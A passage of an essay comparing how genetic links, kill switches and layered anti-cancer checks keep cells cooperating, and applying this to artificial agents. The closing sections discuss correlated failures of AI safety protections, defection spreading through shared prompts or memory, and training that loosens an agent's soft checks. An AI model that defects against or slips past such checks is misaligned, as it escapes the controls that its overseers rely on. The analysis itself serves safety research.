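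This limits how useful the second model is to a designer of artificial agents. Its groups survive and reproduce according to a score that includes cooperation, as did the modules that Wang and colleagues evolved on group totals. The sceptical argument's first premise, that defection scores better, therefore holds for cells within a group but not for the group itself. If teams of agents competed as units and a developer rebuilt each new team from one successful member, tying cooperation to a trait the agents need could keep defectors from taking over a team between rebuildings. It would be much less effective for agents that meet strangers and keep their own earnings.

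Bentley and colleagues mention one exception, in which a cell that stops cooperating sometimes suffers because other cells punish it, rather than because of how its own genes work. This kind of link doesn't depend on relatedness. They think it may explain part of what happens in the slime mould, where one type of cell appears to enforce cooperation by another.

### Evidence from living bacteria

In at least one laboratory experiment, evolution has separated cooperation from the trait it was tied to. In *Combinatorial quorum sensing in Pseudomonas aeruginosa allows for novel cheating strategies* (2020), researchers moved populations of the bacterium back and forth between a food that required public goods and one that required private goods. A mutant that stopped responding to quorum signals would have done badly on the second food, so this was a fair test of the metabolic incentive to keep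 responding.

The bacterium normally makes protease in response to two signals, which have a much stronger effect together than either has alone. The researchers isolated a strain that had changed so that its protease production responded to only one of them. This strain avoided the penalty on private goods and outcompeted its ancestor. It presumably made less protease when both signals were present, since it had lost the stronger response to the two together.

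dos Santos and colleagues cited an early version of this experiment as support for their model. They describe the cheats as having stopped production of the shared trait while keeping the private one. The published account describes a change in what switches the protease on, which is a less complete loss. It also concerns a single evolved strain, so it shows that bacteria can get around such a link but not how often they do. The researchers concluded that the restrictions imposed by private goods aren't enough to explain why cooperation persists in nature.

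If pleiotropy protects cooperation, or if cooperation favours pleiotropy, cooperative genes should have more links to other traits than private genes. Scott (2022), in *Cooperation loci are more pleiotropic than private loci*, tested this prediction across the genome of *P. aeruginosa* by comparing 41 cooperative genes with 274 private ones on three measures of pleiotropy. Quorum sensing controls all of these genes.

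The cooperative genes scored higher than private genes on all three measures. Their proteins interacted with about 65 more proteins on average. They typically had two recorded biological functions, compared with one for private genes. They were active across a range of conditions about 18% wider on the scale Scott used.

The pattern was weaker elsewhere in the genome. Scott also looked at genes involved in antibiotic resistance and in collecting iron. The cooperative genes in these sets had more protein interactions but did not differ significantly on the other two measures. These sets were smaller, so he may have missed a real effect.

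Scott says his data can't establish the direction of causation. dos Santos and colleagues list four reasons a cooperative trait and a private one might be linked: the link is a coincidence, controlling both together is efficient, the link protects cooperation, or cooperation selects for the link. They consider efficiency the most likely. Scott's comparison is some evidence against efficiency, because the private genes he studied belong to the same signalling system and would also benefit from shared control. But it can't distinguish between the last two explanations, and Bentley and colleagues' model also predicts the pattern he found. His measures also include links whose loss wouldn't hurt a cheat.

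A natural example of the link alone preserving cooperation would have to involve cells that aren't closely related. The slime mould doesn't qualify because the average relatedness within its fruiting bodies is 0.98. Relatedness in wild *P. aeruginosa* is unknown, but dos Santos and colleagues expect it to be high because the bacteria grow in patches of identical cells.

They propose to settle the matter with an experiment that keeps relatedness low for many generations in a population where cooperation and a private trait start out linked. If the link protects cooperation, both should last, but if cooperation maintained the link, both should disappear. *An anticipatory mechanism enhances the cooperative behaviors of quorum sensing mutants* (Yuan, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) still described the mechanisms that stabilise cooperation as "incompletely elucidated". In its experiments, a strain with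 a faulty quorum-sensing regulator recovered its normal behaviour after it lost a second gene, so changes elsewhere in the control system can restore cooperation as well as remove it.

### Overlapping a costly gene with an essential one

In an earlier simulation, Frénoy and colleagues (2013) found that genetic links did help populations resist cheats. Dos Santos and colleagues suggest this may be because some of the linked genes in that simulation overlapped, which made them hard to separate. Genetic engineers have since built such overlaps.

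Engineers who modify bacteria have the same problem as the designer of a cooperative agent. A gene that makes a drug or breaks down waste is useful to people but a burden to the bacterium that carries it, so mutants with a broken copy grow faster and take over. The problem is worst for kill switches, which make a cell produce a toxin under chosen conditions to stop the cell from spreading where it shouldn't. As *Genetically stable kill-switch using "demon and angel" expression construct of essential genes* explains, some toxin leaks out even when the switch is off, so cells with a broken switch always have an advantage.

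Two genes can overlap in the same stretch of DNA because cells read DNA three letters at a time. Starting one letter later gives a completely different protein. For example, ATGGCACGT begins ATG, GCA when read from the first letter, and TGG, CAC when read from the second. Changing the fifth letter from C to A turns GCA into GAA in the first reading and CAC into AAC in the second, which alters both proteins. If one of the proteins is essential, selection removes many of the mutations that would have broken the other.

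Tomasz Blazejewski, Hsing-I Ho and Harris Wang published a method for designing such pairs in 2019. According to Columbia University's *Designer proteins come with built in safeguards*, the method is meant to keep engineered genes from escaping into other organisms and from mutating until they no longer work. In *Engineering gene overlaps to sustain genetic constructs in vivo* (2021), Decrulle, Frénoy and colleagues took a related approach and designed an essential gene to fit inside the one they wanted to protect. Their algorithm could create an overlapping reading frame in 80% of genes in the bacterium *E. coli*. When they tested one overlap in the laboratory, a significant fraction, but not all, of the mutations that affected the protected gene also harmed the essential one.

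Neither result showed how long an overlapped gene would keep working in a growing population. *Prolonging genetic circuit stability through adaptive evolution of overlapping genes* (Chlebek, Leonard and colleagues, 2023) tested this with a toxin gene, relE, placed entirely within ilvA, a gene the bacterium needs to make the amino acid isoleucine. Fitting relE inside meant changing about 79% of the amino acids in the overlapping part of the ilvA protein, but the protein still worked. The toxin was too weak at first, and the researchers had to adjust the signal that starts its production.

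They put the pair into a soil bacterium, *Pseudomonas protegens*, and deleted the bacterium's own genes for the same job, so it had no other way to make isoleucine. The bacterium also carried an antitoxin gene that worked only while the researchers supplied a particular chemical. Removing the chemical should therefore kill every cell whose toxin still worked.

The populations grew for 20 days, or about 132 generations. Each day the researchers moved a hundredth of the culture to fresh food, and at intervals they counted how many cells survived without the chemical. The kill switch still worked at the end, and Chlebek and colleagues say this compares favourably with the most stable kill switches so far.

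Other engineers have relied on spare gene copies, so that a cell has to break several genes to escape. In *Genetically stable CRISPR-based kill switches for engineered microbes*, this kept a kill switch working for at least 28 days, although cells with a broken switch began to appear after about 14. An overlap instead harms the cell when it acquires many of the mutations that would let it escape.

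The bacteria evolved despite the overlap. Most populations acquired mutations in the regulatory region of ilvA that lowered toxin production in normal conditions. The cells then had less to gain from breaking the toxin gene, so the kill switch lasted longer. Besides breaking the link or losing both functions, bacteria could therefore reduce the burden by keeping both genes and making less toxin.

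That change was desirable in a kill switch, because the toxin is useful only once the switch is triggered. With a public good, the same change would reduce how much the cell helps its neighbours. An overlap can therefore keep a cooperative gene intact for a long time without keeping the cell's contribution constant.

The protection also depends on the environment. Bacteria that can absorb isoleucine from their food don't need ilvA, just as *P. aeruginosa* doesn't need Nuh where there is no adenosine. When isoleucine is available, a mutation that breaks both genes gets rid of the toxin without harming the cell.

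## Cancer and the layered checks on cells

Chlebek and colleagues protected one costly gene with a single overlap. Animals use many separate safeguards to keep their cells cooperating, and cancer develops when a cell gets past enough of them.

Most cells in an animal cooperate by dividing only when the body needs new cells. A skin cell that does this leaves no descendants after the animal dies, but it supports sperm or eggs that carry almost exactly the same genes. Aktipis, Boddy and colleagues (2015), in *Cancer across the tree of life*, describe cancer as a form of cheating. They list five ways in which cells cooperate: they limit their own division, die when they should, specialise, share food and oxygen, and maintain the material around them. Cancer cells multiply freely, resist death, lose their specialised form, draw in blood vessels and destroy the surrounding material. The researchers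 use "cheating" to mean that a cell breaks a shared rule and gains by it, whether or not it has evolved a strategy for doing so.

### What stops a cell from multiplying

Four kinds of check stop most such cells. The first is a limit on division. Chromosomes get slightly shorter at the ends each time a cell divides, and most human body cells make too little telomerase, the enzyme that rebuilds the ends, to keep dividing indefinitely. The second is apoptosis, or programmed cell death, in which a damaged cell dismantles itself. The third is senescence, in which the cell survives but permanently stops dividing. The fourth is the immune system, which finds and kills abnormal cells.

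Some of these checks respond to the failure of others. Bentley and colleagues give two examples from cancer research as evidence for their view that pleiotropy protects cooperation. Losing the retinoblastoma gene, which restrains division, can trigger apoptosis, and switching on the growth-promoting ras genes can trigger senescence. Neighbouring cells can also push a mutant cell out of the tissue.

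However, the genes for the internal checks are in the cell they restrain, so mutation can disable them. A cell that loses the retinoblastoma gene first will probably die. But a cell that first loses the ability to undergo apoptosis may behave normally for years, and its descendants can then lose the retinoblastoma gene and survive. Dos Santos and colleagues' model of microbes shows the same two-step escape.

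A tumour cell can become harder for the immune system to detect, although it can't mutate the immune system itself. Aktipis and colleagues note that tumours often benefit from the immune response, because inflammation helps them grow.

### Three checks and a billion cells

Suppose a body has a billion cells, and each cell has a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing any given check. About 100,000 cells then lose the first check. If the losses are independent, about 10 cells lose the first two, and only about one body in a thousand has a cell that loses all three.

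The result is very different if the losses aren't independent.

| How the losses occur | Cells expected to lose all three checks |
|---|---|
| Independently | 0.001 |
| After a failure of DNA repair that raises the chance of each loss to 1 in 100 | 0.1 |
| In a lineage that grows to a million cells after each loss | About 100 |
| Through a single change that disables all three in one cell in a million | 1,000 |

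The second row assumes that 1 cell in 10,000 loses its ability to repair DNA. The third row starts from a single cell that has lost one check. If it multiplies to a million cells, about 100 of them lose the second check. If one of those also multiplies to a million, about 100 of its descendants lose the third. Selection among cells therefore contributes much to the loss of all three checks, because each loss that speeds up growth creates more cells in which the next loss can happen.

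A limit on division helps even if it doesn't stop the first mutant. Reaching a million cells takes about 20 rounds of division. A lineage with only 15 rounds left stops at about 33,000 cells, of which about 3 lose the second check.

The gene TP53 is a real counterpart to the last row. Its protein, p53, responds to damage by halting division or by triggering senescence or apoptosis, so losing it weakens several checks at once. Cells can also lose p53's function without a change to the gene. In a blood cancer of clams and other bivalves, according to Aktipis and colleagues, the cancer cells overproduce another protein that traps p53 and inactivates it.

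Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, make the same calculation for methods of keeping AI systems safe. If ten protections each fail 10% of the time and a disaster requires all of them to fail, the chance of disaster is 1 in 10 billion when the failures are independent and 10% when they always coincide. They compare seven alignment techniques and tentatively conclude that the techniques share many of their weaknesses. They therefore recommend often favouring a technique that fails in different circumstances from the others, even if it is less reliable by itself. Adding a protection that works only half the time still halves the risk if its failures are independent, but adding a more reliable one does not reduce the risk if it fails exactly when the existing protections do.

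### Do larger animals get more cancer?

If checks didn't evolve, large animals should have enormous amounts of cancer. In the example, a body with 10,000 times as many cells would need a fourth independent check to keep the expected number of fully unchecked cells at 0.001.

Lifespan should matter even more. Most adult cancers need five or six mutations, according to Lynch (2025), in *Peto’s paradox revisited (revisited, revisited, revisited, and revisited yet again)*. If a cell has a small chance u of acquiring each of six mutations per year, its chance of having all six after t years is about (ut)⁶. This gives a simple formula for comparing species:

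risk ∝ body size × lifespan⁶

The epidemiologist Richard Peto pointed out that real animals don't fit this prediction. *Paradoxical indeed* (Compton, Vincze and colleagues, 2025) repeats his example, in which humans have 1,000 times as many cells as mice and live 30 times as long. By the formula, our risk should be 1,000 × 30⁶, or about 730 billion, times theirs, but it clearly isn't. This mismatch is called Peto's paradox.

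Within a species, size does increase cancer risk. Taller people, for example, get more cancer. *A Test of the Adaptive Lag Hypothesis* (2026) reports that in dogs, cancer is the only cause of death studied so far that becomes more common as breeds get heavier. This may be because breeders made some dogs large too quickly for stronger defences to evolve.

In 2025, researchers disputed whether the paradox also holds between species. Butler, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *No evidence for Peto's paradox in terrestrial vertebrates*, analysed post-mortem records from 263 species of amphibians, reptiles, birds and mammals. They found more malignant tumours in larger species and concluded that the paradox was false. *Cancer Prevalence across Vertebrates* (2025) also found an increase with body mass, but for malignant tumours it appeared only after the analysis accounted for the length of pregnancy.

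Compton and colleagues replied that Peto never claimed cancer does not increase with body size, only that the increase is far smaller than the number of cells would predict. *Peto's paradox's relevance is off the scale* (Simons, 2025) makes the same objection. Lynch concludes that the paradox is false if it means no increase at all, but still holds in the looser sense. The looser sense is the relevant one for cooperation, and Butler and colleagues accept it too, saying that birds and mammals have grown larger without the increase in cancer expected from their size.

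The two groups disagree more sharply about whether the data show defences evolving along with size. Butler and colleagues found fewer malignant tumours in birds and mammals whose ancestors had changed size quickly. In their model, the Asian elephant's history of rapid size change reduces its predicted malignancy by 56%, to the level expected of an animal a tenth of its size. Compton and colleagues object that a high rate of change doesn't show whether a lineage grew or shrank, and that one that shrank may have inherited strong defences from larger ancestors.

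In a second reply, *Divergent understandings in comparative oncology*, Compton, Boddy and colleagues (2026) call the statistical model deeply flawed. They say that in this model, body size adds or subtracts a fixed number of tumours regardless of how many animals the pathologists examined. This description is hard to reconcile with the Poisson regression that Butler and colleagues report using, because in a standard Poisson regression body size multiplies the expected number of tumours. But the reply's reanalysis found no significant link between malignancy and the rate of size change, so the result seems to depend on the method.

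The data may be too thin to settle the question. If 10% of a species develops cancer, there is a 12% chance that 20 post-mortems will find none. *Towards a more robust comparative oncology* (Dujon, Biro and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed several datasets and found that larger mammals had more malignant tumours but were less likely to die of cancer, though both estimates were very uncertain.

### Stronger checks in long-lived animals

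Evidence from genes and cells is more direct. The review *From mice to humans* (2026) describes a study of 16 mammal species, which found that long-lived species gain far fewer mutations per year, so animals of different species end their lives with similar totals. *A Test of the Adaptive Lag Hypothesis* reports that this total varies only threefold across mammals, although body mass varies 40,000-fold.

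Different lineages have strengthened different checks. Elephants have about 20 copies of TP53, and *Divergent evolution of hepatocellular carcinoma genomes in chimpanzees and humans* (2025) describes their p53 signalling as hyperactive. *Insights into a long life without cancer* (Paniagua and Joyce, 2026) explains that bowhead whales, which can live for more than 200 years, rely at least partly on unusually good DNA repair. Dujon and colleagues note that rodents weighing over 10 kg suppress telomerase in their body cells, which limits how often those cells can divide.

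Extra copies of a gene protect against the loss of any one copy, but not against a change that disables the protein they all produce, as happens in the clam cancer. The elephant's extra copies therefore protect it less than the same number of unrelated checks would. They may also help by making damaged cells die more readily.

These checks are evidence that selection can strengthen built-in cooperation as well as erode it. Selection among cells favours those that lose the checks, but selection among animals favours keeping them, because an animal that dies young of cancer leaves fewer offspring.

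### Starting again from one cell

Selection among cells usually has no lasting effect because it starts again in each generation. A tumour in the liver or skin can grow for years, but it dies with its host. The next animal develops from a single fertilised egg, so its cells begin with the same checks and almost identical genes.

Starting each group from a single cell also separates cheats from the cooperators they exploit. Bentley and colleagues point out that a cheat must then found a group alone, whereas in groups founded by two cells it can start alongside a cooperator and exploit it. Most animals also set aside a germ line, the cells that become sperm and eggs, which divides less often than the rest of the body and so accumulates fewer mutations. In Bentley and colleagues' model, requiring groups to reach a certain age before reproducing lowered cooperation because older groups contain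 more cheats, but a germ line reduced this loss.

The restart fails if the founding cell has already lost a check. In the example with a billion cells, every cell would then lack the first check, about 100,000 would also lose the second, and about 10 would lose all three. People who inherit a faulty copy of TP53 have a high risk of cancer, often from a young age. Selection among people works against the mutation, at least when the cancer develops before they have children.

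The sceptical argument usually fails at its third premise, because the pressure on cells to defect rarely lasts beyond one lifetime.

Transmissible cancers are the exception. One tumour of dogs spreads through living cancer cells passed on during mating, and it has outlived its original host by thousands of years. Tasmanian devils pass on facial tumours by biting one another. The blood cancer of soft-shell clams can also spread between clams, and Aktipis and colleagues report that it affects up to 95% of some populations in autumn. These cell lineages no longer depend on the survival of any single host, so selection can keep adapting them to spread. Starting from a healthy egg doesn't protect a clam from cancer cells that come from outside.

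### What carries over to trained agents

A few authors have compared cancer with failures in artificial systems. *Cancermorphic Computing Toward Multilevel Machine Intelligence* (2025) describes cancer cells as disconnecting from the electrical and chemical network through which a tissue maintains its shape. This resembles cutting the link between two homeostatic agents, after which each responds only to its own needs. A forum post, *cancer as a multi agent alignment failure*, treats tumour cells as agents whose local reward no longer matches the organism's. Another, *thought cancer in autonomous swarms*, predicts the same kind of defection among robots that build other robots. All three are analogies and include no measurements of artificial agents.

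*Towards Integrated Alignment* (2025) uses the immune system as a model for combining several ways of detecting misaligned AI. One of its lessons is that detectors also need limits, just as the body removes or suppresses immune cells that would attack healthy tissue.

A developer can easily copy the restart by regularly replacing every agent in a team with a fresh copy of one tested model, which erases any defection the agents have learned since the last replacement. This doesn't help if the tested model already defects when defection is rewarded. Starting again with an untrained network may not help either. Hendrycks notes that even then developers reuse architectures, data and training environments, and an environment that rewards defection will train the next model to defect too.

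Agents can also pass on behaviour without passing on weights. In Pilgrim and colleagues' market, successful prompts spread among agents that all ran the same model. If agents copy instructions from one another or read a shared memory, an instruction to defect could survive even after every agent is replaced, much as a transmissible cancer survives its host. The developer would also have to reset the prompts and the memory.

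The arithmetic of layered checks applies less well to AI agents. Mutations occur at random in individual cells, and a cell that has lost two of three checks has no advantage unless those losses already help it grow. But in a single step, gradient descent can adjust every trainable check that affects the score.

Suppose an agent defects only when three soft checks all let the action through, and each does so 10% of the time, so it defects in 0.1% of cases. If training rewards defection, it pushes all three checks towards letting more through. Raising each from 10% to 11% increases defection by a third. The pressure on one check is proportional to the product of the other two, which is 0.01 at the start but 0.25 once each lets half the attempts through. Loosening one check therefore increases the pressure on the others. Layers still slow the process at first, as a strong soft prior does, because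 the agent rarely tries defecting.

If one of the three checks is a hard constraint, such as a mask, the product is always zero. Loosening the other two then gains the agent nothing unless it can defect in a way the constraint doesn't cover, as it can in Cleanup.
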